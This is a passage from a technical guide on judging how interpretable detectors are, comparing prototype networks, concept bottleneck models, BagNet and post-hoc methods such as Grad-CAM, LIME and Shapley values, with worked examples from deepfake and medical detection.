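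*Creating an Explainable Intrusion Detection System Using Self Organizing Maps* (Ables, Kirby and colleagues, 2022), a paper by an overlapping group, similarly classifies regression, decision trees and self-organising maps as white boxes, and neural networks and isolation forests as black boxes. But an isolation forest is itself a collection of decision trees. Treating a forest of several hundred trees differently from one small tree makes sense because of its size, not its type. Three trees of depth 2 have nine questions between them and are easier to follow than many single trees.

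The self-organising map is a harder case because this neural network works very differently from the example detector. It is a grid of units, each storing a list of values in the same format as a traffic record. When a new record arrives, the program finds the unit whose values are closest to it. A simple detector then gives the record the label of the training records that matched that unit.

To place one record on a map of 20 by 20 units over 78 traffic measurements, a person would have to calculate 31,200 squared differences, which would take almost nine hours at one per second. The map is therefore hardly simulatable, but it is fairly decomposable, because an analyst can read the values in any unit as a typical connection. A buyer could not learn this from the label "white box" or "neural network". Ables and colleagues themselves describe white-box models as only "semi-transparent", which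 seems fair for this one.

### Questions that a computer can answer

Sorting models by type is better justified if a computer, not a person, examines them. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) measures how hard it is for a program to answer questions about a model's decisions. It compares ReLU neural networks with perceptrons (linear models with a threshold) and free binary decision diagrams (which generalise decision trees by letting branches rejoin).

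*Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends this work to the question of how many of an input's features could have been different without changing its label. An investigator might ask this about a connection that an intrusion detector has flagged based on a list of yes-or-no features. The answer supports statements such as "the detector would have flagged this connection even if 12 of its 20 features had been different."

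For a decision diagram, a program can calculate the answer for each node from the nodes below it, working up to the result at the top. The computation grows manageably with the size of the diagram, so a tree with 100,000 nodes is easy to handle. For a neural network, a program can easily check a proposed set of changes by running the network on it, but under the standard assumptions of complexity theory, no method can efficiently find the best set for every network. With 100 yes-or-no features, an exhaustive search would have to check about 10^30 combinations.

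The 2020 paper finds the same ordering more generally. Every question it studies is easier to answer for decision diagrams than for networks, and most are easier for linear models than for networks. Whether decision diagrams or linear models are easier depends on the question.

These results give Neupane and colleagues' classification some support. The large tree is unreadable, but its owner can still get exact answers about it, which nobody can count on for a large network. However, the results concern the hardest cases in each class as models grow, so they don't show much about a particular small model. If the small network's ten inputs were yes-or-no features, a computer could try all 1,024 combinations. The paper also notes that standard complexity classes do not separate shallow networks from deep ones, although many people would expect the shallow ones to be easier to interpret. A person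 can get an exact answer from a program and still not understand the model.

### Measuring what people can follow

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tested simulatability and decomposability with an online quiz about randomly generated mathematical formulas. Some of the simulatability questions gave a formula, such as (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14), with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, and asked which of four numbers was closest to the result, −41. Decomposability questions asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it is always defined. The quiz received 334 responses, each with eight answers.

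They multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence, and fitted a linear model to predict this score from the formula's structure:

score (%) = 79.1 − 0.2a − 0.5b − 3.4c − 4.5d

Here a is the total number of variables, constants and operations, b is the number of operations, c is the number of operations beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as cosines, and d is the number of times one operation counted in c directly contains another. Adding "+ x₃" to a formula lowers its predicted score by 0.9 points. Taking the cosine of the whole formula lowers it by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the formula is itself a square root, for example. Counting the parts of a model therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard to follow.

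The fitted model explained only about half of the variation in scores. Many of the respondents probably came from the universities and the mathematics forum where the researchers had advertised. Virgolin and colleagues also pooled the two kinds of question, assuming that both measure interpretability equally well, so the score doesn't show when people can calculate a formula but not interpret it. Even so, an assessor could copy the quiz, using real alerts in place of random formulas.

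Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied what people gain from being able to follow a model. They ran a series of preregistered, randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The models behaved identically and differed only in the number of input features and in whether participants could see the model's workings or just its predictions.

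As expected, participants who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at simulating its predictions. But they were no better at following the model when that would have helped them. Participants who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

This finding undermines a common argument for simple detectors, that analysts who can follow a detector will catch its errors. An analyst might check that the depth-5 tree applied its questions correctly and still fail to notice that the byte counter was broken. The participants were not security analysts handling alerts, and training might change the result. But a seller who makes this argument should have to show that it holds for the people who will use the detector. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly urge developers of interpretable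 models, in the 2021 version of their paper, to rely on testing over intuition.

### Size limits as a substitute

Testing people is slow, so researchers who compare many models usually set size limits instead. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods on 216 tabular datasets. They limited decision trees to a depth of 6, which allows at most 127 nodes, because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands. Within each type of model, they used size as a stand-in for interpretability, counting the nodes of a tree or the non-zero weights of a linear model.

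Limits like these are conventions. They are easy to check, and the depth-5 tree would pass, but Billa and colleagues state that they did not try to measure interpretability itself. They also applied the limits unevenly. Their settings for logistic regression don't limit the number of inputs, so a model with several hundred weights would still qualify. They assign each type of model to one main criterion: trees to simulatability, linear models to decomposability, and k-nearest neighbours to algorithmic transparency. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues allow all three types to meet all three criteria. The 2026 labels are therefore better read as a rough guide to each type's main strength than as test results.

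Smaller trees can also take longer to find. One method in the comparison searches for the best sparse tree instead of picking questions one at a time. It produced much smaller trees than the usual program but took up to 100 times as long to train.

Limiting a tree's size is not enough to make an image detector both transparent and useful. A tree of depth 6 that worked directly on the example detector's inputs would use at most six of the 150,528 colour values in any photograph. It would be easy to simulate but almost certainly useless. A small tree could detect forged faces only if another component first reduced the picture to a few informative measurements, and the assessor would then have to apply the same criteria to that component.

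### Simple models that people misunderstand

People can draw the wrong conclusion even from a model that meets every criterion. Lipton describes a model that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die and rated those with asthma as lower risk. This matched the data, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment and so had died less often. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed treatment most, patients with asthma would have received less of it, and the prediction would have stopped being true. A doctor could follow the calculation perfectly and still draw a dangerous conclusion, because the model did not include the reason for the pattern.

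The weights of a linear model raise a similar difficulty, because anyone can read them but their meaning depends on the model's other inputs. Lipton notes that the link between vaccination and the risk of flu could be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Vulnerable people may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill, so vaccination can look harmful if the model leaves out what makes them vulnerable.

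The way a model's output is presented also affects how well people understand it, even if the model itself doesn't change. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly 10% of the time when given probabilities and 46% of the time when given natural frequencies, such as "8 out of 100".

In a detector, the equivalent of the asthma pattern is a shortcut. Suppose every attack in the training data came from one laboratory exercise that used port 8080. A depth-5 tree might then flag any connection to that port. The analyst can easily read this rule, which is an advantage over the example detector, where a similar rule could be hidden among 25 million parameters. But the rule seems plausible, and only someone who knows how the developers collected the data would recognise it as a mistake.

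## Checking a detector said to be transparent by design

Some researchers try to make an image detector readable by having a deep network base its decision on quantities that people can recognise, such as similarities to stored training examples, named concepts or scores for small patches of the image. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, claim an advantage for this approach over post-hoc explanation, namely that the network actually uses the explanation to reach its label. (Rudin is one of the group.)

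Even in a detector said to be transparent by design, most of the computation happens in layers that nobody can follow. The assessor therefore has to find out where the readable part begins and whether its quantities mean what their names suggest.

### Prototype networks

ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced, classifies a picture by comparing its parts with parts of training pictures. They tested it mainly on photographs of 200 bird species. Like the example detector, it reduces a picture to a grid of 7 by 7 positions, but with a list of only 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. It also stores ten prototypes per species, and each prototype is a list of the same length. For every prototype, the network calculates the squared distance d² to the list at each position and converts it into a similarity:

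similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.02 gives a similarity of about 3.9, and a squared distance of 0.3 gives about 1.5. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities for each prototype. It then scores each species by adding up these similarities, each multiplied by a weight. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 to a prototype of its wing.

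Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, with extra terms in the loss that pull each photograph towards a prototype of its own species and push it away from prototypes of other species. The second replaces each prototype with the closest list of numbers from a real training photograph of that species, so the program can display the prototype as a picture. The third retrains only the final weights, pushing those that link a species to other species' prototypes towards zero so that the score depends mostly on what the bird resembles.

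Trinh, Tsang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable and Trustworthy Deepfake Detection via Dynamic Prototypes*, adapted this design to forged video. Their Dynamic Prototype Network, or DPNet, takes one colour frame and ten maps of how points in the picture move between frames. It has 50 prototypes each for real and forged video. It measures similarity with a simpler formula, 1 / (1 + d²), which equals 1 for a perfect match. Because the input includes motion, the program can show each prototype as a short clip, for example of a face that jitters unnaturally.

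The 2025 review *This looks like what?* lists three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. An assessor can confirm the first two from the code, but not the third, because it depends on what the distances measure.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have chosen and then uses only those predictions to reach its answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as

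ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns the input x into a list of concept values and f turns that list into the prediction ŷ. They graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and identified birds using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The training images need labels for the concepts as well as for the final answer.

Suppose a face-forgery detector has three concepts: a seam along the jaw, mismatched eyes and a blurred mouth. For one photograph, the network gives them the values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. The last step has weights of 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5 and a constant, or bias, of −2.0:

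z = (2.0 × 0.9) + (1.0 × 0.2) + (1.5 × 0.7) − 2.0 = 1.05

The sigmoid turns 1.05 into a probability of about 0.74. Anyone can check this with a calculator and see that the seam contributed most. An examiner who finds no seam in the photograph can change the 0.9 to 0, which lowers z to −0.75 and the probability to about 0.32. But nobody can check by hand how the network produced the 0.9, because that number comes from the same kind of computation as the example detector's score.

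Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concept values reduced the model's typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

The model has two parts, g, which predicts the concepts, and f, which uses them to predict the final answer. They can be trained in three ways. Independent training trains each part separately, using people's concept labels as the input to f. Sequential training trains g first, then trains f on g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to reduce the loss on the final answer plus λ times the loss on the concepts. If λ is small, the concept values can drift away from people's labels when this improves the final answer.

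In *DF-CBM*, Tsoumplekas, Vanian and colleagues (2026) applied the design to deepfakes. They used a language model to extract visible faults, such as distortions around the mouth, from written descriptions of fakes. They merged faults with similar meanings and dropped any concept with fewer than 750 training examples, which left six concepts. The language model also assigned each concept to the parts of the face where the fault could plausibly appear.

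To score a face, DF-CBM uses one existing network to extract features from a grid of 16 by 16 patches and another to outline the parts of the face. For each concept, it combines the patch features, giving more weight to those in the areas assigned to that concept, and turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. The final step is a weighted sum of the six values plus a constant, as in the example above. Tsoumplekas and colleagues trained the concepts and this final step jointly.

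### Additive patch models

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, took the 50-layer design that the example detector uses and replaced many of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters. In the resulting network, BagNet, each position in the last grid depends on a small square patch of the image, with sides of 9, 17 or 33 pixels depending on the version. A linear step turns the 2,048 features of each patch into a number e, the evidence for a category. The network then averages the evidence over all N patches:

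z = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

Because this formula contains no terms that combine patches, the effects of separate changes add up. If covering one eye lowers z by 0.3 and covering the mouth lowers it by 0.5, covering both lowers it by exactly 0.8, as long as the two covers are more than a patch's width apart. In the example detector, the effects may not add up this way. BagNet also produces a heat map of the patch evidence as a step in its calculation, so no separate method is needed to make one.

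The restriction limits the kinds of evidence a detector can use. Brendel and Bethge remark that, to such a model, five unconnected wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of one. A forgery detector of this type couldn't use a difference in the direction of light on the two sides of a face, because no single patch contains both sides.

Local evidence suits some medical tasks better. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a BagNet to find early signs of diabetic eye disease, such as tiny bleeds and swellings in the retina. Each scan measures 512 by 512 pixels, and the 33-pixel patches start 8 pixels apart, which makes about 3,600 patches. A person adding up their evidence at one patch per second would need an hour. But the researchers also penalised the total evidence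 during training, so the network concentrates it in fewer places for a doctor to inspect.

*A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) combines a BagNet with an attention mechanism that captures relations between distant parts of a scan. In an example of severe disease, a version trained with a penalty showed almost no positive evidence for the other grades. But if the evidence at one spot depends on distant parts of the scan, the effect of covering two spots together may not equal the sum of the effects of covering each one separately. The assessor shouldn't assume that a model has BagNet's properties just because it includes a BagNet.

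### The cost in accuracy

The fairest comparison is with an unconstrained network that has the same underlying design and training data. Several results below use the AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Design | Test | Transparent design | Unconstrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Accuracy on 200 bird species | 79.2% | 82.3% (same base network) |
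| DPNet | AUC on DeeperForensics, a video collection not used in training | 0.908 | 0.836 (same base network) |
| Concept bottleneck, joint training | Accuracy on 200 bird species | 80.1% | 82.5% (same base network) |
| DF-CBM | Average AUC on eight unfamiliar face-manipulation methods | 0.897 | 0.884 (its own version without the bottleneck) |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Correct category among the top five of 1,000 | 87.6% | 90.1% (VGG-16, a different network) |

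The effect on accuracy varies even within one design. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six base networks, and its accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below the ordinary version to 2.9 points above it. Koh and colleagues' joint model was 2.4 points less accurate than the standard model on birds but had a slightly lower error on X-rays.

DPNet's gain in the table probably comes from the motion data rather than from transparency. When Trinh and colleagues removed those data, the AUC on DeeperForensics fell to 0.616, well below that of the ordinary network. Their comparison on familiar data is also hard to interpret. One of their tables lists an AUC of 0.992 for DPNet and 0.923 for Xception, a widely used image network. Another, which uses Xception results from earlier work, lists 0.997 for Xception at the same level of compression. DPNet is either much better than Xception or slightly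 worse, depending on which Xception result is right.

DF-CBM did better with its bottleneck than without it on five of the eight manipulation methods and worse on three. But a buyer could also choose a different detector, and the best black-box detector in the comparison had an average AUC of 0.978. That detector would score a random genuine video as more likely to be fake than a random fake one about 2% of the time, compared with about 10% for DF-CBM. The comparison is not quite even, because Tsoumplekas and colleagues took the black-box results from earlier work and could train DF-CBM only on fakes with concept labels. On DFDC, a collection of videos from a public deepfake-detection contest, the gap was larger, with an AUC of 0.758 for DF-CBM and 0.872 for the best competitor.

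Djoumessi and colleagues' BagNet classified 90.6% of eye scans correctly, an accuracy they describe as comparable to that of an ordinary 50-layer network with the same training. It missed about 29% of the diseased eyes, although many of these presumably had only mild disease, which even specialists find hard to detect.

These results suggest that someone who wants the most accurate deepfake detector available will, for now, have to accept a black box. They don't support a general rule that transparency reduces accuracy.

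### Prototypes that match for the wrong reasons

Brendel and Bethge had already objected to prototype networks in a footnote, pointing out that two images can be close together in a network's internal numbers without sharing anything a person would recognise. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues turned this objection into two tests in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021).

In the first test, they took a photograph in which ProtoPNet had correctly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. They then changed the colour values in part of the picture by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. ProtoPNet now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity, and still named the right species. A larger version of the test used 200 correctly classified photographs and counted a success if any of the five best-matching prototypes moved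 to a chosen wrong place. It succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one base network and 93% with another.

Someone has to craft such changes deliberately, so an assessor might dismiss the result where nobody has a motive to tamper. The second test needed no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of half of the species, as might happen if a developer collected pictures from two sources. The trained networks were 80% to 82% accurate on test photographs compressed in the same pattern, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the uncompressed originals. The similarities to the prototypes also dropped sharply, although the pictures looked almost the same to people. The explanations had highlighted parts of birds and had not shown that compression mattered.

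This second test matters especially in forgery detection, because compression is a known bias in collections of generated images. A prototype detector could display a forged mouth from its training data as a match for the new mouth, when the similarity came mostly from how the two files were compressed. An examiner who saw only the two mouths would probably accept the explanation.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tried repairs. Training on deliberately altered pictures reduced the success rate of the first test to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 20 points. Randomly compressing half of the pictures during training worked better against the second problem. Accuracy was then 74% to 78% with or without compression at test time, and the similarities became more stable, but not completely stable.

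*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) tries to clarify the prototypes themselves by adding an explanation of each one after training. This may help a user, but it is a post-hoc explanation of a model that was meant to be interpretable without one.

*This actually looks like that* (2024) changes the network instead. On retinal scans, ProtoPNet's prototypes covered almost the entire retina, so a match gave very little information about where the disease was. The paper builds the prototype network on a BagNet, which limits each prototype to a small patch of fixed size. This network scored 0.003 to 0.043 lower than a BagNet without prototypes on all eight performance figures. The small patches make clear which pixels a prototype covers, but the network could still match those pixels for a reason people would not recognise.

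Trinh and colleagues also tested how strongly DPNet's prototypes of real and forged video matched videos of the wrong class. Only about 65% of the videos had a similarity below 0.4 to every prototype of the wrong class. When each similarity also had to stay nearly constant over the next five frames, just 22% passed, though that requirement may be unreasonable for a detector that uses motion. Even without it, about a third of the videos strongly matched at least one prototype of the wrong class, so an analyst who saw only the best matches for the winning class would get a one-sided account.

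### Concepts that carry extra information

A concept value can contain more information than its name suggests, a problem known as concept leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a general form of the design in which the network predicts each concept from a separate internal representation. Training ensures that this representation contains enough information to predict the concept, but that alone does not keep out other information.

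Suppose a genuine portrait and a forged one both have blurred mouths, and the forged one also has a pale square in the corner. The network gives "blurred mouth" a value of 0.55 for the genuine portrait and, because of the square, 0.95 for the forged one. Both values are above 0.5, so both count as correct when the developers measure concept accuracy. But with a weight of 1.5, the 0.4 difference adds 0.6 to the forged portrait's z, so the square affects the decision through the value labelled "blurred mouth".

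Some of Koh and colleagues' results are consistent with leakage. On birds, the jointly trained model had an error of 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for the independently trained model, and only the joint model could adjust its concept values to help the final answer. They also trained a joint model on the X-rays with a very small λ. When they replaced its concept values with the correct ones, its error rose slightly. If the values had represented only the named concepts, correcting them should have reduced the error.

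High concept accuracy doesn't show that a network reads each concept from the relevant part of the image. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so if most crows had black wings, they labelled all crows as black-winged. A network could therefore recognise a crow by its beak and report black wings without using the wings at all. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post-hoc methods to see which parts of the input affected the concept values, and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. This finding depends on the reliability of those methods.

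The concepts can still make a model more robust. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The standard model made errors on 62.7% of the test pictures and the joint bottleneck model on 48.2%. Several species share each attribute, so the background predicted attributes less reliably than it predicted species. Concept labels can therefore weaken a shortcut, although an error rate of 48% is still high.

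As a partial safeguard, DF-CBM favours evidence from the areas of the face that belong to each concept. This also seems to help detection, because the average AUC fell from 0.897 to 0.849 without it. However, the patch features come from a vision transformer, a type of network in which each patch's features can draw on the whole picture. A feature from the mouth area may therefore contain information about the corner of the frame.

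Tsoumplekas and colleagues do not report a test for leakage, and their concept results are consistent with a lot of it. They tested the six concepts on about 4,500 genuine images and 6,500 fakes, measuring balanced accuracy, the average of the success rate on images that have a concept and the success rate on images that lack it. DF-CBM scored 67.5%. A detector that separated real from fake perfectly but could not tell the concepts apart, and so reported all six for every fake and none for any genuine image, would score at least 70%. It would be correct on every image that has a given concept and on all the genuine images, which make up at least 41% of the images that lack it.

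This does not prove that DF-CBM works that way. In two examples from Tsoumplekas and colleagues, the concepts that people had marked also contributed most to the score. But the balanced accuracy can't show that the six values measure six different things.

Their interventions don't settle the matter either. They changed the concept values of misclassified images one after another, raising them for fakes and lowering them for genuine images, and the decisions moved in the right direction. If the final weights are positive, arithmetic guarantees this result, whatever the six values measure. A more informative test would replace the values with independent human judgements and check whether the detector remained as accurate.

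### What patch evidence can show

Patch models make some shortcuts easy to find, because a developer can list the patches with the most evidence for any category. Brendel and Bethge did this for the tench, a large fish, and found that BagNet often identified it by human fingers against a greenish background, because many of the photographs showed anglers holding up their catch. The same method would expose the pale square in the corner of a forged face, since the patches containing it would be at the top of the list.

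Djoumessi and colleagues checked their highlighted patches against the visible damage that three eye specialists had marked on 65 scans. About 96% of the highlighted regions contained marked damage, a better result than two post-hoc methods achieved on the ordinary network. On one outside collection the figure was only 66%, probably because its annotators had marked only some kinds of damage. The check did not measure how much of the damage the model had missed.

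They also asked six eye specialists to grade scans with and without the model's help, and in one task showed them boxes around the patches with the most evidence. They report that the model's help improved accuracy on mild disease by 17.5% and shortened screening time by about 25%. Three of the six specialists were among the paper's authors, so an independent repeat would be useful. Still, the result is more encouraging than Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' finding that seeing a simple model's workings made people worse at catching its large mistakes. When the model draws a box around a possible bleed, a doctor can check that spot in the scan itself.

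None of this explains how BagNet turns the 3,267 colour values in a patch into a single number. A doctor may agree that a patch contains a bleed, but the network could be responding to the camera's focus in that patch instead.

### Finding where the transparent part begins

An assessor can locate the boundary with the following procedure, which requires access to the detector's intermediate values.

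1. List every step from the input file to the flag, including the face finder and the threshold. Then work backwards from the flag. Continue as long as a person can calculate each result by hand from the quantities before it and somebody can say what those quantities are supposed to mean. The provisional boundary is usually at the similarities in a prototype network, the concept values in a concept bottleneck and the patch evidence in a BagNet.

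2. Recalculate the score from the quantities at the boundary alone, for a few hundred inputs. If the results differ from the detector's own scores by more than rounding error, information is bypassing the readable part. Koh and colleagues discuss models with a deliberate bypass, which developers may add when the chosen concepts are incomplete. Changing a concept value in such a model no longer shows the concept's full effect.

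3. Find out which pixels can affect each quantity. If the detector draws a box around a mouth, change the pixels outside the box and see whether the value for the mouth changes. In a BagNet, pixels outside a patch cannot affect its evidence. In ProtoPNet, the box only marks where the similarity is highest, and the network may have used much more of the picture to calculate it.

4. Test the names. Ask people to label the concepts or judge the similarities on new images without seeing the detector's values, and compare the results. For a forgery detector, do this among the fakes alone, so that a general sense of "fake" can't pass for six separate concepts. Repeat the test after changes that people would barely notice, such as compression. For a concept bottleneck, also replace the predicted values with people's labels and measure the accuracy again.

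5. Move the boundary towards the flag if the names fail. Suppose the value for "jaw seam" turns out to respond mainly to compression. The assessor should then no longer call the last sum transparent, however easy it is to calculate. For DF-CBM, the most that the assessor could certify is the final step, with its six weights and one constant, and the threshold. The networks that find the parts of the face and produce the six values would remain a black box.

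## Producing a post-hoc explanation and reading what it shows

An assessor usually has to judge a detector as it is, without rebuilding it around prototypes or concepts. For the example detector, that means using a post-hoc explanation. Common methods for producing one use information from different parts of the decision process, so two methods can produce different explanations of the same flag even when neither explanation contains a mistake.

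The analyst also has to choose whether to explain the label, the score s, or the number z that the sigmoid turns into s. A region of the photograph can raise the score considerably without changing the label, if the score would have passed the threshold anyway.

### Grad-CAM

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) describe how to make a heat map from the last layers of an image network. Call the k-th of the example detector's 2,048 final grids A_k. The program calculates how much z would change if each number in the grid rose slightly, using the same backward calculation as in training. It then averages these slopes over the grid's 49 positions:

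α_k = (1/49) × Σ ∂z/∂A_k(i, j)

The averages serve as weights for adding up the grids, position by position:

M(i, j) = ReLU( Σ α_k × A_k(i, j) )

The first sum runs over the positions and the second over the 2,048 grids. The program stretches the resulting 7 by 7 map over the photograph and colours it, often with red for the highest values.

In the example detector, each value in the map before the ReLU is exactly the amount that its position adds to z. The network averages each grid and multiplies the average by a weight w_k, so the slope at every position is w_k / 49. Suppose that only two features are active at the position over the mouth, one with a value of 3 and a weight of 0.8, the other with a value of 1 and a weight of −0.5. This position then adds (2.4 − 0.5) / 49, or about 0.039, to z. The 49 values before the ReLU and the network's final constant add up to z.

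The map therefore explains only the last two steps of the network, the averaging and the weighted sum. It doesn't show what the two active features respond to. The locations it marks are also approximate. Each value covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but after 50 layers the features there can depend on pixels well outside that square, which BagNet's smaller filters prevent. A red patch over the mouth means that the features at that position raised the score, but pixels in a pale square in the corner could still have influenced those features.

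The ReLU removes every position that lowered the score. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only the evidence for one category, and found that maps without the ReLU sometimes highlighted other things too. But in a real-or-forged detector, the removed positions are the evidence that the face is genuine. An analyst can recover them by leaving out the ReLU. Programs also tend to rescale the map to a maximum of 1, so a photograph with a score of 0.51 can have as bright a map as one with a score of 0.99.

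Grad-CAM can mislead when a network ends differently from the example detector. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) consider a network whose last step has a separate weight for each position of each grid. Suppose one grid has the value 2 at both the mouth and the forehead, with weights of 3 and −1. The mouth adds 6 to the score and the forehead subtracts 2. Grad-CAM averages the two weights to 1 and gives both places a value of 2, so the map highlights the forehead even though it lowered the score. HiResCAM instead multiplies each slope by its own grid value before summing, which gives 6 and −2. Draelos and Carin prove that the two methods produce the same map for networks that, like the example detector, average each grid before weighting it.

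### LIME

Grad-CAM requires the network's parameters. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, only requires someone to run the detector many times. It fits a simple formula to the detector's behaviour around one input:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called super-pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of super-pixels greyed out, and record the detector's score for every copy.
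3. Give each copy a weight π = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear formula g to the scores, with one coefficient per super-pixel and at most K coefficients other than zero, so that the sum of π × (score − g)² over all copies is as small as possible.

If the coefficient for the mouth is 0.3, the formula predicts that greying out the mouth lowers the score by 0.3. Explaining one photograph with 5,000 copies would take the example detector about 20 trillion multiply-adds. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain each image for a well-known image network.

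LIME can cover more of the decision process than Grad-CAM, depending on which image the analyst alters. Greying out parts of the finished crop tests only the network. If the analyst greys out parts of the original file instead, each altered copy also passes through the face finder. Covering both eyes might then lower the score because the face finder missed the face and cropped something else. The resulting explanation would be correct for the whole process but misleading about the network.

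Ribeiro and colleagues show that even a rough local formula can expose a shortcut that isn't apparent from a classifier's test accuracy. They trained a text classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out messages. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

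The word worked as an explanation because an analyst can remove a word from a message. Ribeiro and colleagues give a counterexample from images, in which a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The presence or absence of a particular patch can't explain that label. The same problem arises if a forgery detector responds to compression throughout the picture. LIME will still divide the score among the mouth, the cheeks and the background, and the analyst may conclude that something is wrong with the mouth.

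The formula can also fit badly if the detector's behaviour is far from linear even near the original photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the formula fits the copies and reporting this estimate to the user. This doesn't require running the detector again, because it has already scored the copies.

### Shapley values

LIME can give different coefficients for the same photograph when σ changes. Shapley values do not require a choice of σ. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) apply them to models under the name SHAP, treating the parts of the input as the members and the score as the earnings.

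The Shapley value of a region is its average marginal contribution, meaning the average change in the score when the region joins the regions already visible, over every order in which they could appear. For M regions,

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of regions that doesn't include region i, |S| is the number of regions in it, v is the detector's score when only the regions in the brackets are visible, and the sum runs over every possible S.

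Suppose the photograph has two regions, A (the mouth) and B (the jaw line). The score is 0.1 with neither visible, 0.5 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.9 with both. If A appears first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4. If it appears second, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. A's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.55. The gains for B are 0.1 and 0.4, so its value is 0.25. Adding both values to the starting score gives 0.1 + 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.9, the score of the full photograph.

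Now take a purely additive detector, in which A always adds 0.55 and B always adds 0.25:

| Visible regions | Original detector | Additive detector |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Shapley value of A** | **0.55** | **0.55** |
| **Shapley value of B** | **0.25** | **0.25** |

The Shapley values are identical for both detectors, so they can't show that A and B reinforce each other in the original detector but act separately in the additive one. This difference matters to someone disputing a flag. With a threshold of 0.6, the additive detector would flag the photograph because of the mouth alone, whereas the original detector needs both regions. If an examiner showed that the jaw line was genuine and only looked odd because of the lighting, that would undermine the original detector's flag but not the additive detector's.

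*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives a more extreme example. If a model multiplies its inputs together, and the inputs are independent and average zero, every input gets the same Shapley value. With inputs of 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each input receives 6.67.

The analyst can calculate the interaction from the four scores. It is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for the original detector and 0 for the additive one. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) studies pairs of features with the Shapley-Taylor interaction index, which is built on this kind of difference. When there are more regions, the analyst has to choose among several such indices because, as *Beyond Additivity* (2025) points out, the rules that determine a unique set of Shapley values allow more than one measure of interaction.

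*Beyond Additivity* adds that an apparent interaction may come from a distortion of the output. The sigmoid is an obvious candidate. The original detector's four scores convert back to z values of about −2.20, 0, −1.39 and 2.20. If the effects on z simply added up, z would be 0.81 with both regions visible, and the score would be 0.69. Adding the effects on the score itself would give 0.6. The sigmoid therefore accounts for about 0.09 of the interaction of 0.3, and the rest comes from the network.

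#### What Shapley values leave to the analyst

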